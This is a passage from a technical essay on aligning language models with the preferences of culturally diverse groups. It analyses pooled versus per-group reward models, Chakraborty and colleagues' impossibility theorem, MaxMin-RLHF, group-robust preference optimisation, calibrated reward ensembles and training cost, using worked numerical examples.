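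OpenAI has also released CoVal, a dataset closer to the feedback that RLHF uses. About 1,000 people from 19 countries ranked several answers to each prompt, and proposed and rated criteria for what a good answer should do or avoid. OpenAI presents it as a tool for studying disagreement and diagnosing models' behaviour. The sample is small for comparing countries, because an even split would give about 53 people in each, and PRISM's rankings were already unstable with 100.

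In *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024), Anthropic chose a target population, collected principles from the public within it, then trained a model on those principles and evaluated it. The company's current constitution, *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), instead lists five named people, several Claude models and many other contributors as its authors, and acknowledges colleagues and external reviewers. According to the document, its content directly shapes Claude's behaviour. Anthropic has since surveyed the American public and interviewed 81,000 Claude users around the world to understand how people use Claude and what they think about AI development. Interviews on that scale could reach far more cultures than any of the preference datasets, but they record users' hopes and worries about AI rather than comparisons between answers. A developer would have to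 convert them into rules or training examples before using them to train a model.

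## Testing whether one reward model is enough

The cheapest way to use comparisons from several cultures is to pool them and train one reward model. Whether that is good enough depends on how much the groups disagree and how unevenly the data is split between them. A developer can work out part of the answer by calculation, but has to measure the rest.

### What one reward model learns from mixed groups

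The weighted average that a pooled reward model learns, $\bar p = \sum_u \eta(u)\, p_u$, follows directly from the Bradley-Terry loss. For one prompt with two answers, A and B, let $d = r(A) - r(B)$ be the gap between their rewards. Since annotators in the pooled data choose A with probability $\bar p$, the average loss is

$$\mathcal{L}(d) = -\bar p \log \sigma(d) - (1-\bar p)\log\big(1-\sigma(d)\big)$$

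The derivative of the loss with respect to the reward gap $d$ is $\sigma(d) - \bar p$, which is zero when $\sigma(d) = \bar p$, so the best-fitting reward gap is $\ln\frac{\bar p}{1-\bar p}$. The groups affect the loss only through $\bar p$, so training cannot separate one group's preferences from another's.

Suppose 80% of the feedback comes from a group that prefers A 90% of the time, and 20% from a group that prefers it 10% of the time. The fitted probability is $0.8 \times 0.9 + 0.2 \times 0.1 = 0.74$, and the reward gap is +1.05.

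| | Majority | Minority |
|---|---|---|
| Reward gap in the group's own model | +2.20 | −2.20 |
| Reward gap in the shared model | +1.05 | +1.05 |
| Accuracy, own model → shared model | 90% → 90% | 90% → 10% |
| Average loss, own model → shared model | 0.33 → 0.41 | 0.33 → 1.24 |

A model that gave both answers the same reward would have a loss of 0.69. The shared model is much worse for the minority than having no reward model.

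In *Personalized Language Modeling from Personalized Human Feedback*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2024) prove that the shared prediction is always further from the smaller group's preferences than from the larger group's, and that the smaller group's distance grows with the larger group's share. With two groups, the distances are inversely proportional to the groups' sizes. Here the distance is 0.64 for the smaller group and 0.16 for the larger. Li and colleagues call this majority voting, which is slightly misleading because the reward model still records a 74–26 split. The split becomes majority rule only in policy training, if the drift penalty is weak.

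You can't see the problem in the pooled choices, because a fitted probability of 0.74 could equally come from one population that leans mildly towards A. Casper and colleagues cite a proof that binary preferences cannot identify a mixture of reward functions without further context. Halpern and colleagues report that you can't tell an indifferent population from one split between strong opposing preferences with one comparison per person, but you can with two, under mild assumptions. The dataset therefore has to record who made each choice.

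### The impossibility theorem

Chakraborty and colleagues generalise the example to any number of groups. They measure how far apart two groups are by the total variation distance (TV), which for a single pair of answers is the difference between the groups' probabilities of choosing A, or 0.8 in the example. Their lemma is

$$\|\phi^* - \phi_u^*\| \;\ge\; \frac{\epsilon\,(1-\eta(u))}{4D}$$

Here $\phi^*$ is the shared model's weights, $\phi_u^*$ is the weights of a model fitted to group $u$ alone, and $D$ is the maximum size of the features from which the model computes rewards. The group's distinctness, $\epsilon = \mathrm{TV}(p_u, p_j) - \max_{k \ne u} \mathrm{TV}(p_k, p_j)$, is how much further group $u$ lies from a reference group $j$ than any other group does. With two groups, it is the total variation distance between them. The mismatch must be large when a group is distinctive and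 supplies little of the data.

A small group does not always lose out under a single reward model. Suppose there are two large groups of equal size, one choosing A 90% of the time and the other 10%. The average is 50%, which exactly matches the preferences of a tiny third group that is evenly split. The lemma does not guarantee harm in this case, because $\epsilon$ is negative. An earlier version of the lemma used a group's average distance from all the others, which would have implied a loss here too. Chakraborty and colleagues changed it after two readers found an error in the proof.

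The theorem carries the mismatch over to the policy. It concerns the alignment gap, meaning how much reward (net of the penalty for drifting) group $u$ loses because the developer trained the policy on the shared reward instead of the group's own. The proof has four steps:

1. The reward is linear, $r = \langle \phi, \psi(x,y) \rangle$, and the features $\psi$ are bounded by $D$. A small change in the weights can then change a preference probability only slightly, so very different probabilities require different weights.
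2. With unlimited data, the shared model reproduces the weighted average of the groups' probabilities. That average lies at least $\epsilon(1-\eta(u))$ from group $u$'s own preferences, which gives the lemma.
3. The best policy for a reward has log-probabilities that depend on the reward divided by $\beta$, so different rewards lead to different policies.
4. Any policy other than the group's best one scores lower by the group's own reward, and the shortfall is at least proportional to the square of the difference.

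The final bound in the paper's Appendix E is

$$\text{Gap}_u \;\ge\; \frac{\lambda_\psi}{64\,L_\pi\,\beta^2 D^2}\;\epsilon\,(1-\eta(u))$$

where $\lambda_\psi$ depends on how varied the features are and $L_\pi$ on the smallest probability the policy gives any answer. This contains a slip. Step 4 squares the mismatch, but the last line inserts the lemma's $\epsilon(1-\eta(u))$ without squaring it. The correct factor is $\epsilon^2(1-\eta(u))^2$, which is smaller. In the example it is 0.41 instead of 0.64. For two equal groups only 0.1 apart, it is 0.0025 instead of 0.05. The derivation also drops the term that makes the policy's probabilities add up to one, although adding a constant to every reward changes the rewards and leaves the policy alone. The direction of the result is believable, but nobody should use the formula to estimate how large a loss will be.

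The solution for the best policy gives an exact expression for the gap that is easier to use, $\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{shared}} \,\|\, \pi_u)$, where $\pi_u$ is the best policy for group $u$. Suppose the starting model writes A and B equally often. With $\beta = 1$, the minority in the example loses 1.16 units of reward and the majority loses 0.10. With $\beta = 0.1$, the minority loses 2.20, which is its entire reward gap, and the majority loses almost nothing.

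Because the result assumes unlimited data, collecting more comparisons in the same proportions won't help. Changing the proportions only shifts the loss from one group to the other. With equal shares, the fitted probability is 0.5, so the shared model scores the two answers equally even though both groups have clear opinions about them.

The other assumptions are harder to justify. Step 2 needs a single reward that reproduces every average exactly, and usually none exists once there are three answers. Suppose there is an answer C that the majority ranks as far below B as B is below A, and the minority's ranking is the reverse. The averages require a gap of 1.05 between A and B and another 1.05 between B and C, but only 1.34 between A and C, where a single reward would need 2.10. Training therefore has to compromise. A linear reward model can also score one answer below another even when every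 annotator prefers the lower-scored answer, according to a proof described by Halpern and colleagues.

### The test with simulated users

Chakraborty and colleagues first tested a single reward model by using it to train GPT-2, a small early language model, on film reviews. The simulated majority, which accounted for 80% of the data, wanted positive reviews, and the minority wanted short ones. The trained model wrote positive reviews that were too long for the minority.

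The two groups' wishes don't conflict, since a review can be both positive and short, so the failure comes from averaging their preferences. If each group chooses its preferred kind of review 90% of the time and is indifferent to the other group's concern, the fitted probability is 0.82 for choosing a positive review over a negative one, but only 0.58 for choosing a short review over a long one. These probabilities correspond to reward gaps of 1.52 and 0.32, so the reward still favors short reviews, but only about a fifth as strongly as it favors positive ones.

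In a larger experiment, GPT-4 played annotators from two groups. One wanted answers that an elementary school pupil could easily understand, and the other wanted answers that only a PhD student in the field could follow. The researchers varied the ratio of the two groups in the training data and measured how often the single reward model predicted each group's choices. The last column is calculated from their figures.

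| Ratio | Majority accuracy | Minority accuracy | Published total | Weighted by group size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1:1 | 0.668 | 0.704 | 0.686 | 0.686 |
| 2:1 | 0.728 | 0.488 | 0.608 | 0.648 |
| 6:1 | 0.724 | 0.452 | 0.588 | 0.685 |
| 10:1 | 0.716 | 0.42 | 0.568 | 0.689 |

At 2:1, the model already predicted the minority's choices slightly less accurately than a coin toss. The published overall accuracy weights the two groups equally, so it shows the decline. A developer would more often test on data with the same mix as the training set, and would then see an overall accuracy of 0.689 at 10:1, slightly higher than the 0.686 at 1:1, even though accuracy for the minority had fallen by 28 points.

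Accuracy for the majority rose by only about 5 points, all of it between the 1:1 and 2:1 ratios. All eight group figures are multiples of 0.004, which suggests that each group had 250 test comparisons. The standard error would then be about 3 points, so the majority's gain could be partly noise, but the minority's loss is far too large to be explained that way.

The groups were also less opposed than their instructions suggest. When two groups choose different answers, a single reward model can match only one of them, so its accuracies for the two groups can add up to at most 1 plus the rate at which they agree. At a 1:1 ratio, the accuracies add up to 1.37, so the groups agreed on at least 37% of pairs if both judged comparable ones.

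### A test by group for real data

To run this test on real annotators, a developer should hold out people instead of comparisons. Otherwise a model can do well on the test set because it has already seen other choices by the same people. The developer then trains a shared model on all the remaining annotators and a separate model on those in each group, and compares the two on that group's held-out members. If the shared model predicts every group's choices about as well as the group's own model does, one reward model is enough for those prompts.

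*Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models* (Oh, Deepak et al., 2026) reports a similar test on PRISM participants from seven countries. It compared a general-purpose reward model with versions trained further on comparisons from a single country. Average accuracy on held-out people rose from 58.6% with the general model to 62.1% with the country-specific ones. Accuracy rose most for Mexico, from 51.6% to 60.9%, hardly changed for Australia, and fell for South Africa, from 64.1% to 61.8%.

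Some of Mexico's nine-point gain may come from learning what PRISM's prompts and answers look like rather than from a cultural difference, because the general model had not been trained on PRISM. A model would learn this from any country's comparisons. The test lacks a control model trained on the same number of comparisons from people in other countries. If Mexico's own model still scored higher than that control, the difference would reflect Mexicans' preferences.

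A result like South Africa's is also ambiguous because a group's own model has far less training data than a pooled one, so it can score lower simply because it is undertrained. Training it on a quarter, a half and then all of the group's comparisons would help to check this. If accuracy is still rising with all the data, the test has not shown that the shared model suits the group.

A reward model's accuracy should be compared with another model's rather than with 100%. Casper and colleagues list studies in which annotators agreed with each other, or with the researchers, only 63 to 77% of the time. In *PEBS* (Raj, 2026), a reward model trained on data from 1,113 PRISM participants predicted the choices of 278 others with 64% accuracy, which may not be far from the best possible.

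Accuracy also misses some errors. In the worked example, the shared model is right about the majority 90% of the time, as often as the majority's own model, but it is underconfident, which only the loss shows. Raj proves more generally that accuracy can't detect differences in how people use a rating scale, because multiplying a person's scores by a positive number or adding a constant never changes which answer scores higher. Correcting for those differences on PRISM left accuracy at 68.3% but improved the Bradley-Terry loss by 5.7%. Developers should report both measures for each group, since policy training uses the size of the rewards as well as their order.

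The result depends on which groups the developer compares. Raj checked whether age, gender, region, education, politics or fluency in English explained how PRISM participants used the rating scale. Only gender had a detectable effect, and it accounted for 1.8% of the variation in people's baseline scores. Rating habits are not the same as values, but Zhang and colleagues' five-country survey also found that most disagreement was within countries. A shared model could therefore pass a test by country and still fail a group found in every country. It would be sensible to repeat the test on groups identified by clustering people's choices.

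### Telling the reward model who is asking

The theorem applies to a single reward function that gives an answer the same score whoever is asking. A single network can avoid this limit by taking the group or the person as an extra input, $r(x, y, u)$. In the example, it can then return a reward gap of +2.20 for the majority and −2.20 for the minority. The extra input has to change how the model weighs an answer's features, because a constant added for each group would cancel in every comparison.

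Li and colleagues' method, P-RLHF, learns a short vector for each user and feeds it to the language model along with the prompt. Unknown users get a generic vector, so the model relies on shared preferences for them. *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning* (2024) instead infers each user's hidden type from their choices and makes the reward depend on it.

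Training may still make poor use of the input. *PAFO* (Zhao, Ni and colleagues, 2026) tested these methods on DSP, a dataset in which some preference styles are rare. Its figures imply that the minority made up about 15% of the test data.

| Reward model | Minority accuracy | Majority accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Standard Bradley-Terry training | 31.5% | 78.8% |
| Variational preference learning | 30.9% | 77.2% |
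| Group preference optimisation | 33.7% | 78.2% |
| P-RLHF | 69.7% | 78.4% |

P-RLHF more than doubled accuracy for the minority, with almost no loss of accuracy for the majority. With the two other personalised methods, the minority's accuracy was about the same as with standard training. Zhao and colleagues attribute this to the loss function, which still sums over everyone's comparisons, so common preferences dominate training even when the network could represent rare ones. Personalised reward models therefore need to be tested on each group separately, just as shared ones do.

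### When groups truly conflict

One objection to the theorem is that the problem doesn't come from the reward model, since no training method can satisfy both a group that wants A and a group that wants B if everyone gets the same answer. This objection is correct but incomplete. Giving each group its own reward model, as MaxMin-RLHF does, lets the developer see what each group wants, but a single policy still can't give both groups the answer they want.

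Much of the harm in the experiments was avoidable, though. The film reviews could have been both positive and short, and the groups played by GPT-4 agreed on a good share of the pairs. A policy with information about who is asking can also give different answers to different people. In an open conversation, the choice is rarely limited to two answers. For example, someone whose parents oppose a job abroad might welcome an answer that gives weight to both the parents' wishes and the job.

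If a conflict remains and the policy cannot tell users apart, the developer needs a rule for combining the groups' rewards. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) argues for averaging them. Preference comparisons determine each group's reward only up to an added constant, and these constants don't change which policy is best under a weighted average. A rule that compares how well off the groups are requires an extra assumption about where each group's zero lies.

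Standard RLHF averages the groups' choice probabilities, which can give a different winner from averaging their rewards. Suppose 80% of people choose A over B 65% of the time, and the other 20% choose A only 2% of the time. The pooled probability of choosing A is 0.524, so the shared reward model favours A. The groups' own reward gaps are +0.62 and −3.89, and their weighted average is −0.28, which favours B. Probabilities cannot go below zero, so pooling limits how much the smaller group's near-unanimity can count. Whether it should count for more is a question of fairness, which developers implicitly decide when they pool the comparisons.

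## Training a reward model for each group with MaxMin-RLHF

Chakraborty and colleagues proposed MaxMin-RLHF in response to their impossibility theorem about using a single reward model for everyone. One of its algorithms sorts people into groups and learns a separate reward model for each group. The other uses these rewards, which may conflict, to train one policy, improving it for whichever group it currently serves worst.

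### Sorting people by their choices

A developer who already knows the groups, for example because they are countries, can simply train a reward model on each group's comparisons. Otherwise, Chakraborty and colleagues find the groups by expectation-maximisation, a general method that alternates between guessing hidden labels and fitting models to the guesses. The developer decides how many groups there are, starts with that many reward models, and repeats two steps:

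1. Assign each person $h$ to the reward model that makes all of that person's recorded choices most probable:
$$\hat u(h) = \arg\max_u \prod_{(x,y_c,y_r) \in D_h} \sigma\big(r_{\phi_u}(x,y_c) - r_{\phi_u}(x,y_r)\big)$$
where $D_h$ is the set of comparisons that person $h$ made.
2. Retrain each reward model, with the usual Bradley-Terry loss, on the comparisons of the people assigned to it.

Suppose five people each judge ten pairs of answers to questions like the one about the job abroad. In every pair, one answer puts the family's wishes first and the other the person's own plans. Ana picks the family-first answer 9 times, Ben 8, Chen 7, Dina 2 and Eli 1. To keep the arithmetic short, each of the two reward models is a single number, the probability of choosing the family-first answer. The models start at 0.90 and 0.50.

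| Round | People assigned to model 1 | People assigned to model 2 | Models after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ana, Ben | Chen, Dina, Eli | 0.85 and 0.33 |
| 2 | Ana, Ben, Chen | Dina, Eli | 0.80 and 0.15 |
| 3 | Ana, Ben, Chen | Dina, Eli | no change |

In the first round, model 1 gives Chen's choices a probability of $0.9^7 \times 0.1^3 = 0.0005$ and model 2 gives them $0.5^{10} = 0.001$, so Chen joins model 2's group. Retraining then fits model 2 more closely to Dina's and Eli's preferences. In the second round, model 1 gives Chen's choices eight times the probability that model 2 does, so Chen moves to model 1's group.

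Sorting people into groups is harder when the groups differ less. Suppose one group chooses the family-first answer 60% of the time and the other chooses it 40% of the time. Even with two perfectly accurate reward models, MaxMin-RLHF would put someone with 19 comparisons (the median in PRISM) in the wrong group about 19% of the time. With 67 comparisons (the median in Community Alignment), the error rate would be about 5%.

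Choosing the number of groups is also difficult. Park, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation*, analysed a similar clustering method and found that with more clusters, the people in each are more alike, but each reward model has less data to learn from.

### Training the policy for the worst-served group

The policy's objective is

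$$\max_\pi \; \min_u \; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mathcal{P},\, y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\big[r_{\phi_u}(x,y)\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

At each step, the algorithm estimates the average reward of the current policy's answers under every group's reward model. It picks the group with the lowest average and makes one PPO update to increase that group's reward, with the usual penalty for drifting from the reference policy.

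To continue the example, suppose the policy can give three answers, and the two reward models score them as follows.

| Answer | Group 1 (Ana, Ben, Chen) | Group 2 (Dina, Eli) |
|---|---|---|
| Family's wishes first | +0.69 | −0.87 |
| Own plans first | −0.69 | +0.87 |
| Takes both seriously | +0.50 | +0.50 |

If the policy starts by writing these answers 60%, 30% and 10% of the time, its average reward is 0.26 for group 1 and −0.21 for group 2. The algorithm updates the policy towards group 2 because its average is lower. If the shares then become 30%, 50% and 20%, group 1 averages −0.04 and group 2 averages 0.27, so the next update is towards group 1. Each of the first two answers becomes more likely after one update and less likely after the other. The third becomes more likely after both, because each group rates it above the policy's current average. Ignoring the drift penalty, the policy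 ends up writing the third answer every time, and the average reward is 0.50 for both groups.

This result depends on the zero point of each group's reward scale, which can't be determined from the comparisons. Adding 1 to all of group 2's rewards would leave every predicted choice unchanged, but group 2 would seem better off. The best max-min policy would then put the family first 64% of the time and take both seriously only 36% of the time. Neither published algorithm has a step for setting the zero. A sensible convention would be to subtract each group's average reward for the starting model's answers, so that the score measures how much the group has gained from training.

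### What the experiments found

Chakraborty and colleagues first tested MaxMin-RLHF on the film reviews described earlier. When GPT-2 was trained with a single reward model, it wrote reviews that were too long for the 20% minority. With MaxMin-RLHF, it wrote short, positive reviews. As in the toy example, the same answer could suit both groups.

The minority in this experiment had a 20% share. Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz (2025), in *SharedRep-RLHF*, repeated the experiment with smaller minorities and found that MaxMin-RLHF needed a share of about 20% to bring the minority near parity with the majority. In two further tests, they compared the minority's average score with that of a max-min policy trained on the true rewards. The minority wanted mainly positive reviews in the film-review test and long, Socratic explanations of school problems in the maths test.

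| Minority's share of the data | Film reviews | Maths problems |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.590 | 0.239 |
| 5% | 0.628 | 0.137 |
| 10% | 0.647 | 0.194 |
| 15% | not tested | 0.317 |
| 20% | 0.673 | 0.296 |
| True rewards | 0.808 | 0.415 |

The gap to the last row comes from errors in the learned rewards. MaxMin-RLHF trains the minority's reward model only on the minority's comparisons, so a small group can get priority in policy training while the policy learns little about what the group wants. A culture that supplies 2% of the comparisons would be in this position.

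#### Simulated users with opposite tastes

For the larger experiment, Chakraborty and colleagues used Tulu2-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, and again simulated the users with GPT-4. They kept the school-pupil and PhD groups and added two more pairs of groups with conflicting instructions. In one pair, one group wanted concise answers and the other wanted very informative ones. In the other pair, one group wanted friendly answers and the other wanted unfriendly ones. Each pair formed one dataset, with 30 users per group for training and 10 for testing. With equal numbers from both groups and the number of clusters set to two, the sorting algorithm placed every user correctly after four rounds on all three datasets.

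The researchers then trained policies and had GPT-4 judge, by each group's preferences, whether the policies' answers to 50 prompts were better than the original Tulu2-7B's. The table shows the percentage of comparisons that the trained policy won. The ratios show the mix of users whose preferences were used to train each single reward model, and the first group in each pair is the majority.

| Training | School pupil | PhD student | Concise | Informative | Friendly | Unfriendly |
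|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MaxMin-RLHF | 57.50 | 60.00 | 54.50 | 56.00 | 57.78 | 55.56 |
| Single, 1:1 | 56.00 | 51.97 | 53.73 | 54.00 | 55.85 | 52.62 |
| Single, 2:1 | 57.78 | 44.00 | 55.55 | 51.72 | 55.56 | 48.89 |
| Single, 6:1 | 54.81 | 48.00 | 52.14 | 49.40 | 58.06 | 46.67 |
| Single, 10:1 | 55.11 | 45.08 | 53.96 | 45.98 | 56.00 | 45.00 |

The largest gaps are for the PhD group, which preferred the MaxMin policy's answers 60.00% of the time, against 44.00% for the policy from the single reward model trained at 2:1 and 45.08% at 10:1. These comparisons may overstate the method's benefit, because the paper doesn't give the mix of users behind the MaxMin policies, and the sorting test used equal groups. Against a single reward model trained on equal groups, the second group's gain shrinks to 8 points in the first dataset, 2 in the second and 3 in the third. With 50 prompts, each win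 rate has a standard error of about 7 points, so none of these gains is convincing alone. Still, the second group did better under MaxMin-RLHF in all twelve comparisons and the first group did better in nine, so the method seems to have done little harm to the majority.

One policy pleased both groups even though their instructions were opposite. The win rates of 57.50 and 60.00 add up to 117.50, so if ties were rare, both groups preferred the trained policy's answer on at least 17% of the prompts. Since an answer can't be both easy for a school pupil and intelligible only to a specialist, part of the gain must come from qualities that both groups like, such as being correct and complete.

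The experiments also lack a policy trained on the average of the two learned rewards, so it is unclear how much of the benefit came from learning two reward models and how much from favouring the worse-served group. The evidence is even weaker for cultural alignment. The groups differed in style and agreed about much less than people from different countries do. GPT-4 judged the results and also played the users, following a script that real people don't have. The algorithm also knew in advance that there were two groups, whereas the number of clusters in a real population is unknown.

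### Should the worst-served group decide?

The max-min rule comes from social choice theory, which studies how to turn many people's preferences into one decision. Chakraborty and colleagues base it on the economist Amartya Sen's egalitarian principle that a society should maximise the utility of its worst-off member. The rule is attractive for cultural alignment because a group's size doesn't affect the outcome, so a small culture can't lose merely by being outnumbered. It is also practical, because developers rarely know who will use a model in a year's time. The lowest group score is the lowest average that any mix of these groups could experience, so raising it protects against the worst mix.

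One objection to MaxMin-RLHF is that it may greatly lower the other groups' rewards for a small gain to the worst-off group. Suppose answer A gives nine groups a reward of 3 and a tenth group 1, while answer B gives all ten groups 1.1. Three rules from social choice theory compare these answers differently.

| Rule | Maximises | Winner | Does moving a group's zero matter? | Does rescaling a group's rewards matter? |
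|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | Average reward | A, by 2.8 to 1.1 | No | Yes |
| Nash welfare | Product of rewards | A, by 19,683 to 2.6 | Yes | No |
| Max-min | Lowest reward | B, by 1.1 to 1 | Yes | Yes |

Nash welfare is a compromise that still favours equality. In an example from the social choice survey by Halpern and colleagues, one answer is worth 2 to everybody, and another is worth 3 to half the people and 1 to the rest. The averages are equal, but Nash welfare multiplies the values, so it favours the first answer because $2 \times 2$ is more than $3 \times 1$. MaxMin-RLHF offers only one aggregation rule, while Park and colleagues analyse a family of rules that all satisfy six axioms from social choice theory.

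The last two columns of the table matter because reward models are bad at measuring the zero point and scale of a group's rewards. The zero point is arbitrary, and the scale depends on how consistently the group's members choose, so hasty annotators shrink their own group's rewards. Max-min is the only one of the three rules that is sensitive to both errors. Mukherjee and colleagues state a lemma that the lowest-scoring group is always the one with the least decided preferences, which would partly avoid this problem. The lemma can't be right as stated, because adding a constant to a group's rewards can lift it out of last place without changing how decided its preferences are.

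Random error also gives badly measured groups more influence. If ten groups are equally well served and each score has a standard error of 0.1, the lowest measured score will be about 0.15 too low on average, and training will then optimize the policy for that group. Small groups have the largest errors, so the algorithm will mistakenly pick them most often. It is hard to justify letting a reward model trained on very little of a small group's data determine the policy, even if the moral case for that group is strong.

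People could also exploit the rule by exaggerating their dissatisfaction. Park and colleagues consider this risk for any method that combines feedback, and compare it to users who leave extreme ratings online to shift the average. They propose asking annotators to give each answer a probability instead of choosing one, and charging each annotator an amount calculated to make honesty the best strategy. Data-labelling companies seem unlikely to do this with hourly workers.

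An egalitarian can reply that most of these problems have partial fixes. A developer can set a common zero, require a minimum amount of data per group, or maximise a blend of the lowest and average rewards. The gap between the rules is also narrower than it looks. The ideal max-min policy has the form

$$\pi(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\sum_u \alpha_u r_u(x,y)/\beta}$$

which is the best policy for a weighted average of the groups' rewards. The weights $\alpha_u$ add up to 1 and are zero for every group that isn't tied for last place. Max-min and the utilitarian rule thus both average rewards, but under max-min the weights come from the optimisation, while a utilitarian developer fixes them beforehand, for instance by population.

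Another approach avoids zeros and scales by using only the share of people who prefer one answer to another. A maximal lottery is a set of probabilities for writing each answer, chosen so that no other set would beat it on average in the population. Suppose three equal groups rank three answers A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B. A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each by two to one, so the maximal lottery gives each answer a probability of one third. According to the survey by Halpern and colleagues, no rule given one anonymous comparison per person can guarantee a smaller worst-case loss of average welfare, apart from minor terms. But if one answer beats every other by majority vote, it gets a probability of one, so a minority with 20% of the population can lose every disagreement.

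### Group-robust preference optimisation

Ramesh, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF*, pursue the same goal without any reward models. (They abbreviate their method to GRPO, which is unrelated to the reinforcement learning algorithm of that name.) It minimises the DPO loss of the group with the highest loss:

$$\min_\pi \max_g \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\pi, D_g)$$

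Here $D_g$ is the set of comparisons from group $g$. The prompt also includes the group's name or description, so the policy can give different groups different answers. This removes much of the conflict that a MaxMin policy faces, if the developer knows which group each user belongs to.

The algorithm gives every group a weight and multiplies it at each step by a factor that grows exponentially with the group's loss, so the focus shifts gradually to the worst group instead of switching abruptly. If two groups start with equal weights, their losses stay at 0.9 and 0.5, and the step size is 0.5, then after ten steps the expected ratio of their weights is about $e^{0.5 \times 0.4 \times 10} = 7.4$ to 1, which gives the first group 88% of the weight. The algorithm also corrects for the amount of data from each group, so supplying fewer comparisons doesn't reduce a group's influence.

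A group can have a high loss because its members disagree, even if the policy serves them well. If members choose one answer 60% of the time, even a perfect prediction has a loss of 0.67. If they choose one answer 90% of the time, the minimum is 0.33. The algorithm would keep giving weight to the divided group after its predictions for that group could no longer improve, while its predictions for the united group might still improve. Comparing each group's loss with the lowest loss that a model trained only on that group can achieve would be fairer, but would require training those models.

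#### Tests with answers from several countries

Ramesh and colleagues tested their method on real survey answers from Nigeria, Egypt, India, China and Japan, with 309 to 712 questions per country. They first fine-tuned Gemma-2B, a small model from Google, on each country's most popular answer to each question. They then built training pairs by matching that answer with another chosen at random. The group-robust version of a DPO variant improved results for the worst-performing country and narrowed the gap between countries, averaged over five runs.

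During training, the weights shifted towards two groups on which the model was less accurate at the start. If the paper numbers the countries in the order it lists them, these were Egypt and Japan. Japan had the most questions of the five countries, so correcting only for unequal amounts of data would not have addressed the model's lower accuracy there.

The design keeps one country's preferences from overriding another's, but it doesn't protect minorities within a country. If 55% of Indians choose an answer, the training pairs present it as India's preference. Choosing an option in a survey also differs greatly from choosing between two replies in a conversation. *APPA* (2026), a later method for training fairly on several groups' feedback while the data stay with each group, also relies on surveys, using cross-national questions to train models of 0.6 to 3 billion parameters.

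Comparisons of chatbot answers would make a stronger test, but a developer needs enough people in each country. *PLURAL* (2026) reports that PRISM has only nine participants from India, nine from Japan, and one each from Brazil and Malaysia, which it considers too few to train country-specific models. Community Alignment is more promising, since *PLURAL* still had 53,988 rows from that dataset for India and 32,648 for Brazil after keeping only the prompts that annotators had written themselves.

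### Ensembles that match the split of opinion

MaxMin-RLHF assumes that each person belongs to the same group on every subject. Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, object that preferences depend on context, and that people who match on every recorded trait can still disagree sharply. Someone may agree with one set of people about religion and another about humour. Their method therefore ignores who made each choice and trains a small ensemble of reward models whose rankings split in the same proportions as the annotators' choices. If 70% of annotators prefer answer A to answer B, reward models with 70% of the total weight should score A higher.

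An ensemble of $k$ reward models with weights $\alpha_j$ is $\varepsilon$-pairwise calibrated if

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\Big(\sum_{j=1}^{k} \alpha_j \mathbf{1}[r_j(x,y_1) > r_j(x,y_2)] - p^*(x,y_1,y_2)\Big)^2\right] \le \varepsilon$$

where $p^*$ is the share of annotators who prefer $y_1$, and $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 when the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. The number of reward models needed grows only in proportion to $1/\varepsilon$, however many annotators there are. A simple argument shows why. Take $k$ annotators at random and give each one's preferences an equal vote. The expected squared error is $p^*(1-p^*)/k$, which is never more than $1/(4k)$. So 25 reward models are enough for a typical error of 10 percentage points.

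In practice nobody has those annotators' complete preferences, so the researchers build the ensemble one model at a time. The first model learns from the recorded split, each later model learns from the ensemble's remaining error, and the procedure then readjusts all the weights. If a pair splits 70–30 and the first model picks the popular answer, it overestimates that answer's share by 0.3. Training on this error pushes the next model towards the other answer, and weights of 0.7 and 0.3 would then match the annotators' split exactly.

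Halpern and colleagues trained ensembles of eight reward models, based on Llama 3 8B, on each of four datasets, three with human annotators and one with scores from other models. On new prompts, ensembles of only two to four models matched the split of opinion better than any single model that picks one answer, and the gains levelled off at about six. This comparison favors the ensembles because it scores the single model as if it predicted unanimity on every pair, when a single ordinary Bradley-Terry model can predict a 70–30 split. The stronger argument for an ensemble is that it can supply several coherent viewpoints from which to train different policies, which a single Bradley-Terry model can't do.

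The developer can train a policy on each reward model, then either show users answers from several policies, let them choose a policy, or pick one at random according to the weights. Random choice gives minority views their share of the answers, but people still often get answers meant for someone else. The reward models also don't correspond to identifiable groups, such as Indians or Brazilians, because many different populations could produce the same splits.

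An ensemble could include a reward model with extreme views, much as one extreme group could steer a max-min policy. Halpern and colleagues prove that a developer can remove outliers without losing much calibration, but the guarantee is weak where people disagree most. To count as an outlier, a reward model must disagree with the population more than twice as often as the best possible one. On MultiPref, one of the four datasets, an average of 37% of annotators reject the more popular answer, so even the best reward model disagrees with people at least 37% of the time, and only a model that disagreed more than 74% of the time could be removed.

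The method needs several annotators for each comparison, which rules out most of PRISM but not the shared prompts in Community Alignment.

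## Counting the computing cost as cultures are added

A common objection to training a reward model for every culture is that it takes too much computing. *Improving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Efficient Reward Model Ensemble* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) raises this objection to any set of separate reward models, since a developer has to train them all and load them all to score an answer. Measurements of the computing required are scarce. The survey *RLHF* (2025), which covers cultural alignment, notes that research in this area typically ignores cost and speed, and Chakraborty and colleagues published no running times for MaxMin-RLHF.

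By a rough estimate, training the reward models takes hardly any more compute as cultures are added, provided the total amount of feedback stays the same. Running them during reinforcement learning does take more compute, and they also take up more memory.

### Training the reward models

Language models read text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. As a rule of thumb, reading one token takes 2 arithmetic operations per parameter, one multiplication and one addition. Training on a token takes about 6, because working out how to change the parameters takes about 4 more.

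Take a reward model with 8 billion parameters and a dataset of 50,000 comparisons. If each answer and its prompt together run to 500 tokens, the dataset has 50 million tokens, and one pass through it takes

$$6 \times (8 \times 10^9) \times (5 \times 10^7) = 2.4 \times 10^{18}$$

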